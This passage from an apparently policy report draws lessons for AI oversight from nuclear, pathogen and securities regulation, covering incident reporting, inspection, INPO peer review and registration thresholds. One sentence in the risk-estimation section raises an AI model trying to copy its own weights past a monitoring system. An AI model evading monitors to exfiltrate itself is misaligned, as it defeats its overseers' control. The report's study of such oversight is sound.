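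The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, is also rewriting its biosafety rules. They now cover work with engineered genetic material at the institutions it funds. A draft from August 2026 would extend them to natural pathogens and toxins that threaten human health, and would require each institution to get NIH approval every four years for a written promise to comply (NIH (2026)).

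Both policies depend on federal money. A university that accepts it must report once a year any privately funded research of the banned kind, but a company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar controls. The select agent law binds everyone, but it covers only listed agents. A privately funded company that tried to make an unlisted virus more contagious could therefore escape both that law and the new policy, even though the new policy covers every agent. The new policy leaves private research to a working group and states that a complete ban would need a new law.

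### Lessons for AI

Officials could not simply add AI models to the list of pathogens. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of laws the government could already use, puts the select agent programme among the less promising options. Anderson-Samways and Acharya instead treat it as a model for new legislation, and admit that some of their lessons come from general reasoning or what AI experts already believed.

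Their best-supported lesson is that a licence can apply to research and be limited to the most dangerous work, as the programme has done for more than twenty years. Their claim that it does so effectively is less well supported. It is based on the ten suspensions and revocations, the eight refused experiments and interviews with three people who had worked for the CDC. This evidence shows that the programme sometimes stops risky work, but not how many accidents or thefts it has prevented.

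Anderson-Samways and Acharya also argue that AI rules should combine a checklist for known dangers with case-by-case risk assessment. The bird flu experiments show what a checklist can miss, but there is much less evidence that risk assessment works better. They cite an article in *Science* that praises parts of the Canadian system, and one interviewee who had a good impression of it but had never worked there. They do not compare accident rates in the two countries.

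They also suggest slowing or pausing AI development when nobody can assess the risk reliably, by analogy with the National Research Council's finding that nobody can predict a microbe's behaviour from its genes. The analogy is reasonable for a model that a company has not yet trained, but weaker for a finished one, because the company can test the model itself, whereas nobody can ethically release a new virus to see how many people it infects.

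Finally, they note that the pathogen rules followed terrorist attacks, so equally strict rules for AI research might have to wait for a disaster. Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent, because Congress required licences for commercial reactors before the first one ran.

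## Reporting events and near misses

Regulators learn about most failures at licensed plants and laboratories from their operators. Nuclear power has the most detailed reporting rules of the three sectors. These rules took their present form after an accident that the lessons of an earlier near miss could have prevented.

### The warning that did not reach Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost part of the water supply to its steam generators. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water. The operators turned them off because a gauge reading led them to think the system was full, but steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water towards the gauge. After about 20 minutes the operators realised that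 the valve was open and closed another one behind it. The reactor was at only 9% of full power and suffered no damage.

In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned in an internal memo that the same mistake at full power could have left the core without water. Dunn wanted the company to tell its customers' operators when it was safe to turn the pumps off. Another department raised an objection, nobody resolved it, and the company never sent the instructions. James Creswell, an inspector at the NRC, also pressed his concerns about Davis-Besse for months before he met two of the commissioners on 22 March 1979.

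Six days later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same company. The same kind of gauge misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling and left the valve open for more than two hours. A presidential commission later found that such valves had already stuck open nine times at the company's plants. Both the manufacturer and the regulator had the information the operators needed, but neither had assigned anyone to work out what other plants should know. The NRC set up an office to analyse operating experience that year, and in 1980 it began requiring prompt telephone notice of significant events.

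### What a plant has to report

The telephone rule, 10 CFR 50.72, sets three deadlines (eCFR, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*). A company has one hour to call after it declares an emergency or after its operators deliberately depart from the technical specifications to protect the public. It has four hours if a running reactor shuts down unexpectedly, emergency cooling water enters the reactor, or the company plans a press release about a safety matter. Events with an eight-hour deadline include serious damage to a safety barrier and the transport of a contaminated person to hospital.

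During the event, the company must also report anything that gets worse and any plant behaviour that its staff do not understand. According to NRC training material, events must be reported this quickly because the agency may have to act immediately and because it needs accurate information if the public is alarmed.

The eight-hour list also covers near misses. A company must call if it finds a fault that "could have prevented" a safety system from doing its job, even if nobody needed the system at the time. This part of the rule applies if a mechanic discovers that both of a system's two pumps contain the wrong oil, but not if one pump breaks while the other is ready to run.

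A second rule, 10 CFR 50.73, requires a written report within 60 days of discovery. According to eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, the company must describe the event clearly enough for someone who understands reactors but does not know the plant. It must also give the cause of each failure, if known, the make and model of each failed part, any similar events at the plant, and what it will do to prevent a recurrence. These details let engineers at other plants check whether they have the same part. The report only has to name someone who can answer questions about it, so an operator who turned the wrong switch can stay anonymous.

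Suppliers report under a third rule, 10 CFR Part 21. Suppose a manufacturer finds bad solder in a batch of relays sold to eleven plants. The plants may not have had any failures yet, and only the manufacturer knows who all the customers are. It has 60 days to work out whether the defect could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report. If it decides that the defect could create such a hazard, its staff have five working days to tell a director or responsible officer. The company then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report. If the manufacturer cannot judge the danger because it does not know how the plants use its relays, it must tell the customers so that they can judge it themselves.

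### From a broken insulator to a national warning

On 30 January 2012, a porcelain insulator broke in the switchyard at the Byron plant in Illinois, where Unit 2 was running at full power. The break disconnected one of the three conductors that together bring outside electricity to the plant, and the reactor shut down automatically. Protective relays should then have cut off the faulty supply so that the emergency diesel generators could take over, but the relays would act only if two voltage measurements both fell, and only one did.

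Safety equipment stayed connected to the bad supply, and some motors drew too much current and stopped. The plant lost cooling for the seals on its main reactor pumps, and those seals can leak reactor water if they overheat. After about eight minutes, the operators worked out what had happened and opened the breakers by hand. The diesels started and restored power.

The operators declared an "unusual event", the lowest of four emergency classes, which required them to call the NRC within an hour. On 1 March, four weeks before Byron's written report was due, the NRC sent other plants an information notice explaining why the relays had not worked. In July it required every plant to explain in writing how it would detect a lost conductor. Many plants had the same weakness, and in 2013 the industry agreed to install equipment to fix it.

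The NRC could have learned this earlier. In 2007, workers walking through the switchyard at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania found that one conductor of an outside power line had been disconnected for 26 days without setting off an alarm. The plant reported this, but the NRC did not demand answers from plants nationwide until after Byron. As with Davis-Besse, the first event did no damage, and the people who knew about it did not work out how much worse it could be at another plant.

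### How close an event came to a meltdown

The NRC started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to identify the reports that matter most. Analysts start from a probabilistic risk assessment of the plant and mark the equipment that failed during the event as failed. Equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failure, because it might not work if the same event happened again. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that an event like this one would damage the core.

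For Byron, the NRC estimated the risk of core damage at about 1 in 10,000, the same risk a reactor would face in a whole year at the NRC's benchmark rate.

The calculation is slightly different when staff discover a fault before anything has gone wrong. To illustrate with round figures, suppose a plant loses outside power once every 25 years on average, and one of its two diesel generators was broken for 30 days before anyone noticed. Suppose also that the other generator fails to run 5% of the time, and that in one case in ten the staff cannot restore power before the core overheats.

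- Chance of losing outside power in those 30 days: 0.04 × 30/365 ≈ 0.0033
- Chance of core damage with one diesel broken: 0.0033 × 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁵
- Chance of core damage with both diesels available: 0.0033 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷

Subtracting the last figure from the one before gives the extra risk due to the fault, about 1 in 64,000. The NRC calls an event a precursor if the extra risk is at least 1 in a million, so this one would easily qualify. The threshold for a significant precursor is 1 in 1,000. The last significant precursor in the NRC's annual reviews up to 2023 was at Davis-Besse again, in 2002, when workers found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. The NRC put the extra risk at about 6 in 1,000.

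The 5% is the weakest number in the example because it is right only if the first diesel's fault had nothing to do with the second. If both had the same badly made part, the second might fail half the time, and the risk would be ten times as high. Analysts try to allow for such shared causes, but they have little data on them. Models also leave out any accident that nobody has thought of. The estimates are therefore better for ranking events than for measuring exactly how dangerous each one was.

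AI developers could not yet do this calculation with much confidence. Nuclear engineers know roughly how often a diesel generator fails to start because plants test their generators every month and record the results. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a monitoring system would miss an AI model trying to copy its own weights, and the rate would probably change with each new model.

### The dispute over telephone notices

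In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to abolish all telephone notices except those for emergencies. Furstenau (2024), in *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, asked the commissioners to approve a proposal that went about half as far. The proposal would have dropped six kinds of notice, including those for emergency cooling water entering the reactor and for faults that could have disabled a safety system. Plants would still have had to report unexpected shutdowns of a running reactor by telephone, so a repeat of the 1977 event at Davis-Besse would probably have led to a call.

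NRC staff argued that the agency would still learn of the other events from its inspectors at the plants and from the 60-day written reports. Industry commenters told the NRC that losing the notices would not hurt them, and several said they learned mainly from the written reports, which are meant for that purpose. At Byron, however, the NRC sent its warning before the written report was due.

One staff member formally objected that the change would make the agency less open and shift work to the inspectors. The NRC now normally posts each notice on its website by the next business day, but under the proposal the public would have heard about some events only when the written report appeared. Another staff member suggested keeping several of the notices but allowing more than eight hours for them.

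Furstenau put the expected net benefit to the NRC and the industry at about $3.7 million over the lifetime of the rule, or roughly $40,000 for each operating reactor. That small saving is a weak reason to give up early public notice of a disabled safety system. A better argument for dropping trivial reports is that they take up the time of the people who have to spot the important ones. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) had already cut reports of events with "little or no safety significance". In September 2026 the NRC proposed further changes to the notices for non-emergency events and to the rules on reporting defects, as part of a larger package (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

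### Laboratories and Texas A&M

A laboratory registered for select agents must report a theft or loss to the programme as soon as it discovers it, and must also tell law enforcement. This applies even if someone later finds the missing vial. The laboratory must also report any release immediately. Releases include exposures inside the laboratory, so a researcher who tears a glove while handling an infected mouse may have had a reportable exposure. The laboratory must then submit a written form within seven days, and officials may inspect the laboratory after a serious loss or release, as Anderson-Samways and Acharya note.

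In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University cleaned a chamber used to expose mice to airborne *Brucella* bacteria and caught brucellosis, a disease that causes recurring fever. The university knew by April but did not tell the CDC. That year it also failed to report blood tests suggesting that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

Edward Hammond, who ran a small watchdog group called the Sunshine Project, uncovered both cases by requesting documents under the Texas public records law. The university reported the brucellosis in April 2007, a year late. In June the CDC suspended all select agent research at the university. Inspectors then found that vials were missing, experiments had been run without approval and people had worked with agents without authorisation. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty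 in the programme's history.

Federal inspections had not caught any of this. Hammond had to use the Texas records law because federal law protects information about registered laboratories. The Texas law would not have applied to a private company in the same way.

The reporting deadlines differ in length and also in what starts the clock:

| Report | First notice due | What starts the clock | Written account due | Who can normally see it |
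|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor emergency | 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency | 60 days from discovery, if the event is on the written-report list | Public |
| Unexpected shutdown of a running reactor | 4 hours | The event | 60 days from discovery | Public |
| Serious damage to a reactor safety barrier | 8 hours | The event | 60 days from discovery | Public |
| Defect in a nuclear part | 2 days | A director or responsible officer learns of it | 30 days from the same point | Public, except trade secrets |
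| Theft, loss or release of a select agent | Immediately | Discovery | 7 days | Officials; the public gets totals |
| Cyberattack on a listed company (Form 8-K) | 4 business days | The company decides that it is material | The same filing, with later additions | Public |

The deadline for reporting a cyberattack does not begin until managers have made a judgement that they may prefer to put off, so a report can come later than the short deadline suggests. Operators have much less room for delay after a reactor shutdown, because the control room computer records the time. The deadline for suppliers also begins only after a decision, but the rule limits the delay by setting a deadline for the evaluation.

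### More accidents or more honesty

Laboratories sent the CDC 16 reports of theft, loss or release in 2004 and 269 in 2010, according to Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012), who worked on the programme. These totals alone do not show that laboratories became 17 times as dangerous.

Most of the rise was probably due to increased reporting rather than more accidents. Three researchers at Boston University caught tularaemia, another disease caused by a select agent, in 2004. If accidents had become 17 times as common by 2010, about 50 people should have been infected that year, but Henkel and colleagues counted only 11 laboratory infections in the whole period from 2004 to 2010. These numbers are small, and a laboratory can hide an infection, as Texas A&M did. But that case also gave other laboratories a reason to report more, because it showed them what could happen if they didn't.

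By the late 2010s the programme was receiving around 200 reports of releases a year, a handful of reports of losses and almost none of thefts. A fairly steady total might mean that laboratories have stopped improving, or that safer laboratories are reporting smaller mistakes. Nobody can work out the accident rate without knowing how much work the laboratories did, and the programme does not publish the hours people spent handling agents.

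Changes in reporting rules can also distort event totals. When the NRC narrowed its reporting requirements in 2000, some events dropped out of the count even though they had not become rarer.

It is safer to judge progress by events that are hard to conceal. When a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, grid operators notice the lost power. American reactors averaged several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year each in the early 1980s, and have averaged less than one since the late 1990s. This is good evidence that companies run their plants better, but weaker evidence about the risk of rare accidents that could melt a core. For events that are easier to hide, inspectors can search maintenance records or medical files for incidents that should have been reported. If they find few, the official count deserves more trust.

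A regulator that ranks companies by their number of reports gives them a reason to report less. This would be especially dangerous with AI developers, because there are so few of them that journalists would publish the ranking the same day.

### Confidentiality and immunity

People disagree about whether someone who reports a mistake should be safe from punishment. The usual model for protecting people who report mistakes comes from aviation. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake there about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

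The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead and removed the names. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually escape a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns about the violation some other way. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots who have committed another violation in the past five years.

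Nuclear companies get no such promise. The NRC can penalise a company for a violation that the company itself reported, and failing to report is a separate violation. But the agency rarely fines a company for a minor problem that the company found and fixed itself. Federal law forbids companies from punishing employees for raising safety concerns, and the NRC accepts complaints in confidence.

Supporters of immunity point out that a near miss may have only one witness, who has good reason to keep quiet. Opponents reply that a company could use a report to escape punishment for something it would have had to admit anyway. The public also cannot check whether the regulator acted on a confidential report. The two sides are right about different cases. Immunity produces the most new information when it covers an individual's honest mistake that did no harm and left no trace, and much less when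 it covers a company's serious accident that inspectors would find in its records.

The same distinction would work for an AI developer. An engineer who accidentally switched off a monitoring system for an hour would be much like the United crew, and might report it only if that were safe. A developer that discovered the theft of its model's weights would be closer to Texas A&M. The law should require it to report the theft, and a promise of immunity would mostly spare it a penalty.

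## Inspection and peer review

A company that wants to hide a mistake has to consider whether someone will find it anyway. At a nuclear plant, someone is fairly likely to find it, because the NRC has inspectors working there all year.

### Inspectors at the plant

Each operating plant has at least two resident inspectors, NRC employees who have an office on the site and can go almost anywhere without notice. Federal rules forbid the company to warn its staff that an inspector is on the way. A resident might read the overnight control room log, sit in on the managers' morning meeting, and then watch mechanics test an emergency pump. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect areas such as welding and radiation protection.

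Resident inspectors can keep asking about a problem after a visiting team has left. At the Oconee plant in South Carolina, a backup safety system failed a test at one of three reactors, and the company resisted testing the same system at the other two. The resident inspectors pressed until it did, and the system failed at both. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), which often criticises the NRC, describes the case in a review of the agency's work in 2010.

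An inspector who works at a plant for years may start to see things as its managers do. The NRC therefore normally moves resident inspectors after seven years, and it requires each of them to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site.

Even full-time inspectors see only a sample of what happens, about 5% according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2012). Inspectors recorded 846 findings of the lowest grade in 2011, and the group calculated that a complete search might have produced another 16,074. That estimate is probably too high, because inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble. But companies clearly have to find most of their own faults, so NRC inspectors also examine how well they do it.

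### From a finding to a response

Until 2000 the NRC graded each plant about once every two years, using a method that many people considered inconsistent and subjective. The Reactor Oversight Process replaced that method and rates every reactor every three months, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*.

The ratings combine inspection results with performance indicators, a set of figures the company sends the NRC every quarter. One indicator is the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year's running. If there are more than three, the indicator turns from green to white. Inspectors check the company's figures and look at what the indicators do not cover.

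When an inspector finds a failure that is more than minor, analysts estimate how much it raised the plant's yearly risk of core damage. This estimate determines the colour of the finding, which largely determines what the NRC does next. For failures that do not fit this calculation, such as a badly run emergency drill, the NRC uses decision charts.

| Colour | Extra risk of core damage in a year | What one such finding leads to |
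|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | The company fixes the problem; normal inspection continues |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of the problem and its causes |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection, including whether other equipment has the same weakness |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | A review of the whole plant and its management, with senior NRC officials involved |

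In the earlier example, the diesel generator that was broken for 30 days added a risk of about 1 in 64,000. If the company should have noticed the fault, the finding would be rated yellow.

The NRC used to rely more on fines, but they often arrived long after the violation and cost less than the repairs, according to the NRC's *ROP Framework*. The agency now generally reserves fines for offences such as deliberately misreporting information or punishing workers who raise safety concerns. Extra inspections start sooner than fines did, and the company knows in advance what will trigger them.

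The system still depends on individual judgement, especially about what counts as minor. A report with no violations can mean that the plant followed the rules or that the inspector missed something. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to distinguish between these explanations. If one inspector regularly reports fewer violations than others at comparable plants, some of the difference probably comes from the inspector. Feinstein found that detection rates varied between inspectors, so a plant's record depended partly on who inspected it.

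In 2013 the GAO found that the NRC's regional offices also differed in how they identified and resolved findings. Two years later the NRC trained inspectors to apply the threshold consistently, and the number of green findings fell. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) separates problems that inspectors had to spot from those revealed by equipment failures. The first kind fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020. Much of the drop probably reflects a change in what inspectors wrote down, though the plants may also have improved.

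### INPO

After Three Mile Island, utilities realised that one company's accident could shut down everyone's reactors. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared danger.

An INPO team usually has about 20 members, including some who work at other plants, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. A reviewer who runs a control room will notice a careless handover between shifts even if it breaks no rule. A review takes five or six weeks, two of them on site, according to NEI Nuclear Notes' *BP Spill Commission Recommends Self-Regulator for Oil Industry Based on Nuclear Model* (2011). INPO compares plants with the best practice in the industry, a higher standard than the legal minimum. It grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and does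 not publish the grade.

INPO presents the grades to chief executives at an annual conference, where the head of a badly run utility has to face colleagues whose companies could suffer for its mistakes. A poor grade can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because the utilities' mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets them. The insurer also requires INPO membership.

In Rees's best-known case, from the mid-1980s, INPO repeatedly criticised how Philadelphia Electric ran its Peach Bottom plant, but little changed. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the company could no longer earn money from it. INPO then told the company that its senior management was to blame, and this pressure led both the chief executive and the president to leave in 1988. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on having the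 NRC behind it.

In INPO's reviews, as in confidential incident reports, people speak more openly but the public learns less. In 1993 the anti-nuclear group Public Citizen compared INPO's secret reports with the NRC's public ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. The NRC's reports mentioned fewer than half the shortcomings that INPO had found, although NRC inspectors could read INPO's findings. The NRC was not at fault for some of these omissions, since INPO also criticises things that are legal, but residents near the plants could not tell which shortcomings those were.

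INPO became a model for other industries after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling recommended that oil companies police themselves in a similar way, as a supplement to government enforcement. The companies set up a safety centre in 2011 but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for them, whereas INPO leaves lobbying to a separate organisation.

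### Whether plants became safer

Since 2020, American reactors have had about half as many unplanned shutdowns a year as in the first five years of the Reactor Oversight Process, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. The yearly number of accident precursors has fallen by about 60% since 2000. These figures come from the NRC's 2026 staff paper, where the trends were essentially the same after allowing for reactors that had closed. The figures cannot show how much inspection contributed, because INPO's reviews, better equipment and changes of ownership all affected the same plants.

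From the late 1990s, utilities transferred about half of American reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices, while the rest stayed with utilities whose prices the states regulated. Many people feared that the new owners would cut corners. Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, compared how safety changed in the two groups. After a transfer, the expected number of unplanned power changes that could start an accident fell by 17% relative to the other plants, fires by 46%, and the more serious enforcement actions by 35%. Workers' collective radiation exposure fell by 25%.

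The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but they are good evidence against a large decline in safety. The figure for power changes is the most trustworthy because power changes, like shutdowns, are hard to conceal. The number of enforcement actions also depends on what inspectors notice.

Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners took more care because they lost sales every day a reactor was shut down. She adds that this explanation depends heavily on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that an owner about to retire a reactor might skip repairs. On this account, inspection and the profit motive work together. The study could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, which is the main reason for inspecting reactors.

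### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

During a refuelling shutdown at Davis-Besse in spring 2000, a photograph showed streams of rust running down the reactor's lid. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections*, the owner assumed that water had leaked onto the lid from above and restarted the reactor. Staff also had to replace the filters of air monitors inside the containment building far more often than normal because rust kept clogging them.

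In August 2001, after other plants had found cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor lid, the NRC asked plants at high risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its plant's next planned shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made that decision largely to spare the company expense.

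In March 2002 workers found that corrosion had made a hole the size of a football in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the cooling water. At a later U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a member of Congress complained that the NRC had rated the plant green in every area until the hole was found. INPO's reviews had missed the corrosion too.

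FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly given the agency false information about their inspections of the lid. But inspectors were at the plant throughout and could have investigated the rust in the filters. Staff had explained away each sign separately, and no performance indicator measured how much steel was left. The GAO told Congress in 2006 that the oversight process had paid too little attention to safety culture, which includes whether a company takes such signs seriously, though the NRC had by then begun to change this.

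Following the inspection procedure does not guarantee that inspectors will find a defect either. In 2020, pipes in an emergency water system at Diablo Canyon in California leaked because of corrosion hidden under their insulation. NRC inspectors had examined the system two months earlier. When the inspector general questioned their work, NRC staff replied that they had followed the procedures.

### Fewer inspection hours from 2026

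In March 2026 the NRC approved the largest cut to routine inspections since the Reactor Oversight Process began, a reduction of 38% (NRC, 2026). A typical plant with two reactors required 2,165 hours of inspection a year in 2000 and 2,012 before the cut, which would leave about 1,250. The resident inspectors will stay. Under the commissioners' instructions to NRC staff, regional teams will be smaller or visit less often, and the team that checks how a company finds and fixes its own problems will come every three years with two fewer members.

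Inspectors will also record fewer minor problems. The NRC has rewritten its screening manuals to include numerical thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Companies must still fix violations that fall below these thresholds. At least one employee formally objected to the new screening, but the NRC did not publish the objection.

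The NRC expects security inspections to use about half as many resources as before. The agency used to run mock attacks to test each plant's guards. By 2028 the companies will run these drills themselves while NRC staff watch, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

NRC staff argued that plants had improved much faster than inspection hours had fallen, and that some inspections rarely found anything. These are reasonable grounds for moving hours to more productive work, but weaker grounds for cutting the total. Plants achieved their good record while their operators expected around 2,000 hours of inspection a year, and the staff conceded they could not calculate how many hours were enough.

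One of the cuts reduces the time spent checking for corrosion by boric acid, which ate through the lid at Davis-Besse. Many plants have since installed lids with more resistant metal parts, so the reduction may be safe. But 25 years with few findings is weak evidence about a failure that might happen once in 50 years. In comments the NRC received in 2017, the Union of Concerned Scientists opposed replacing engineering inspections with companies' own assessments. It argued that companies often fail to find hidden faults even when trying to.

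### Laboratories and the Dugway shipments

Laboratories that hold select agents have no resident inspectors. Officials visit before each renewal, at least every three years, and after serious incidents. They also make spot checks, often unannounced, as Anderson-Samways and Acharya describe. The inspectors are government employees who work from checklists based largely on the federal biosafety handbook. Checklists help even experts remember every step, but a laboratory that knows the list can prepare for it, which is one reason to arrive unannounced.

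The GAO reviewed the programme in 2017 and found that it was not fully independent, because the CDC and APHIS run high-hazard laboratories of their own. The agencies had reduced this conflict by having APHIS lead inspections of the CDC's laboratories. The GAO also found that the programme had not assessed whether its inspections focused on the greatest risks. Some laboratory staff and outside experts thought that inspectors spent too long checking inventories, which cannot reveal every theft. Inspectors usually had strong technical knowledge but needed more training to keep up with new research. The GAO suggested learning from Britain, where inspectors can consult outside experts.

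Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, treated anthrax spores with radiation to kill them and sent them to other laboratories, which used them to test detection equipment. In May 2015 a company in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that was supposed to be dead. Dugway had sent live spores to 86 laboratories over about a dozen years, according to a Pentagon review that July, but nobody fell ill. Of 33 batches still in storage, 17 contained live spores.

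Inspectors could enter Dugway's laboratories because it was registered for anthrax. But the rules treated killed spores as harmless, so the recipients did not have to register and nobody in the programme had to approve the shipments. Dugway tested only a small sample from each batch for surviving spores. An independent test of the product finally found live spores. In 2017 the government began requiring laboratories to prove that their methods for killing select agents work.

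### How often the SEC examines advisers

The SEC has far more firms to inspect than the other two regulators. In 2013 it examined about 9% of registered investment advisers, and about 40% had never been examined. It later moved staff from examining brokers to examining advisers, and in most years since 2017 it has examined about 15% of advisers. The SEC and FINRA together examine roughly half of brokerage firms each year.

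If the SEC examined a random 15% of advisers each year, about one in five would still be unexamined after ten years (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). In practice it examines those that seem riskiest, which makes better use of its staff if its information is accurate. Much of that information comes from the advisers' own forms, so a dishonest adviser may look less risky than an honest one, as Madoff did.

### What an AI inspector would need

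Inspectors need access, technical skill, independence and enough time, and these can conflict. A resident inspector has excellent access but may grow too sympathetic to the company. Reviewers from other companies have the skill but share an interest in the industry's reputation. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes and found that those with weak verification, enforcement or resources had more frequent compliance gaps.

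Staff numbers should be the easiest part of inspecting AI developers. Placing two resident inspectors at each of six frontier developers would take twelve people, while the SEC has to cover more than 15,000 advisers. Hiring qualified people would be harder, because governments have struggled to recruit AI experts, as Anderson-Samways and Acharya note. The inspectors would also need to see training records, security alarms and the models that staff use internally, since reviewing only the released product could miss as much as reviewing only Dugway's paperwork.

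Borrowing reviewers from other AI developers would solve the shortage of skilled reviewers, but they could take valuable secrets back to their employers. When INPO began, most utilities had their own territories and lost little by showing one another how they worked, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Retired engineers or staff on long secondments might be safer reviewers.

Mitch and colleagues compare a voluntary industry certificate with a government regime in which officials inspect developers in person and try to break into their systems. They expect the certificate to achieve less security because losing it would mainly damage a company's reputation. Neither regime exists yet, but their judgement is supported by what happened at Peach Bottom, where years of criticism from INPO achieved less than one order from the NRC.

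## Who has to register: thresholds, lists and exemptions

Inspectors visit only the organisations that the law covers, and it did not cover the laboratories that received live anthrax from Dugway. Officials can rarely measure danger directly, so every register uses something easier to check, such as how many shareholders a company has or which microbe a laboratory holds.

### What counts as a security

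American securities law starts with a legal test of whether something is a security. In the 1940s the W. J. Howey Company sold strips of Florida orange grove, mostly to people who also paid it to grow and sell the fruit. Howey regarded these as land sales, but in 1946 the Supreme Court held that it was selling securities, because the buyers had put money into a common enterprise and expected profits from other people's work. Courts have since applied the test to chinchilla farms and digital tokens. Sellers cannot avoid the test by renaming a product, but sometimes nobody knows whether the product is a security until a court has ruled.

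Many securities that meet the test are still exempt from registration. A company can sell them privately, mainly to institutions and wealthy people, who are presumed able to protect themselves. The SEC estimated that exempt sales raised about $2.7 trillion in 2019, compared with $1.2 trillion from registered sales. Theranos, a blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million privately while hiding how few tests its machine could perform. Its investors may have been able to afford the loss, but the company also gave patients unreliable test results.

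A private company must still register once it has enough assets and shareholders. The SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* gives the threshold as more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with either 2,000 holders or 500 holders who are not "accredited" (roughly, wealthy or professional investors). Before 2012, the statutory threshold was $1 million in assets and 500 holders of any kind, according to the SEC. A broker that holds shares for 300 clients normally counts as one holder, so a company can have many more investors than officially counted holders.

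### Archegos

Bill Hwang's hedge fund pleaded guilty in 2012 after American authorities accused it of trading on illegal tips. Fortune (2021) reported that the SEC banned him from managing clients' money, so he opened a family office, Archegos, to manage his own. A family office does not have to register as an adviser if it has only family clients, the family owns and controls it, and it does not offer its services to the public, according to Patterson Belknap's *SEC, CFTC and SDNY Charge Archegos Capital Management and Its Owner*.

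The exemption is harder to justify when a family's bad bets lose other people's money as well as its own, as happened with Archegos. The SEC (2022) alleged that between March 2020 and March 2021 Archegos grew in value from $1.5 billion to more than $36 billion, and its exposure to share prices rose from $10 billion to $160 billion. Most of its bets were swaps, in which a bank bought shares and passed the gains and losses on to Archegos. Price (2022) points out in *Explainer-Why Archegos Capital was in U.S. regulators' blind spot* that investors who own 5% of a company must normally say so publicly, but Archegos did not own the shares. Each bank saw only its own trades with Archegos. When the shares fell, Archegos could not pay, and the banks lost roughly $10 billion. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024.

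If Archegos had been a registered hedge fund adviser, it would have reported its borrowing to the SEC, though it grew so quickly that a quarterly report might have come too late. Since November 2021, dealers have had to report swaps like those Archegos used to databases that regulators can search. The SEC also proposed making investors disclose large swap positions themselves, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025, according to its *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025).

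### Kilograms of plutonium

The NRC sets thresholds for nuclear material by mass. Almost anyone who holds plutonium needs some kind of licence, but the strictest security rules begin at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so these thresholds are clearly tied to the danger.

A buyer can still get around a threshold by collecting several amounts that each fall below it. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources that a terrorist could scatter with explosives, and the NRC's national database tracks only the more powerful ones. In 2016 the GAO reported that its investigators had invented a company, obtained a licence for a source below the tracking threshold, and arranged purchases that together exceeded it.

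### Reedley and Las Vegas

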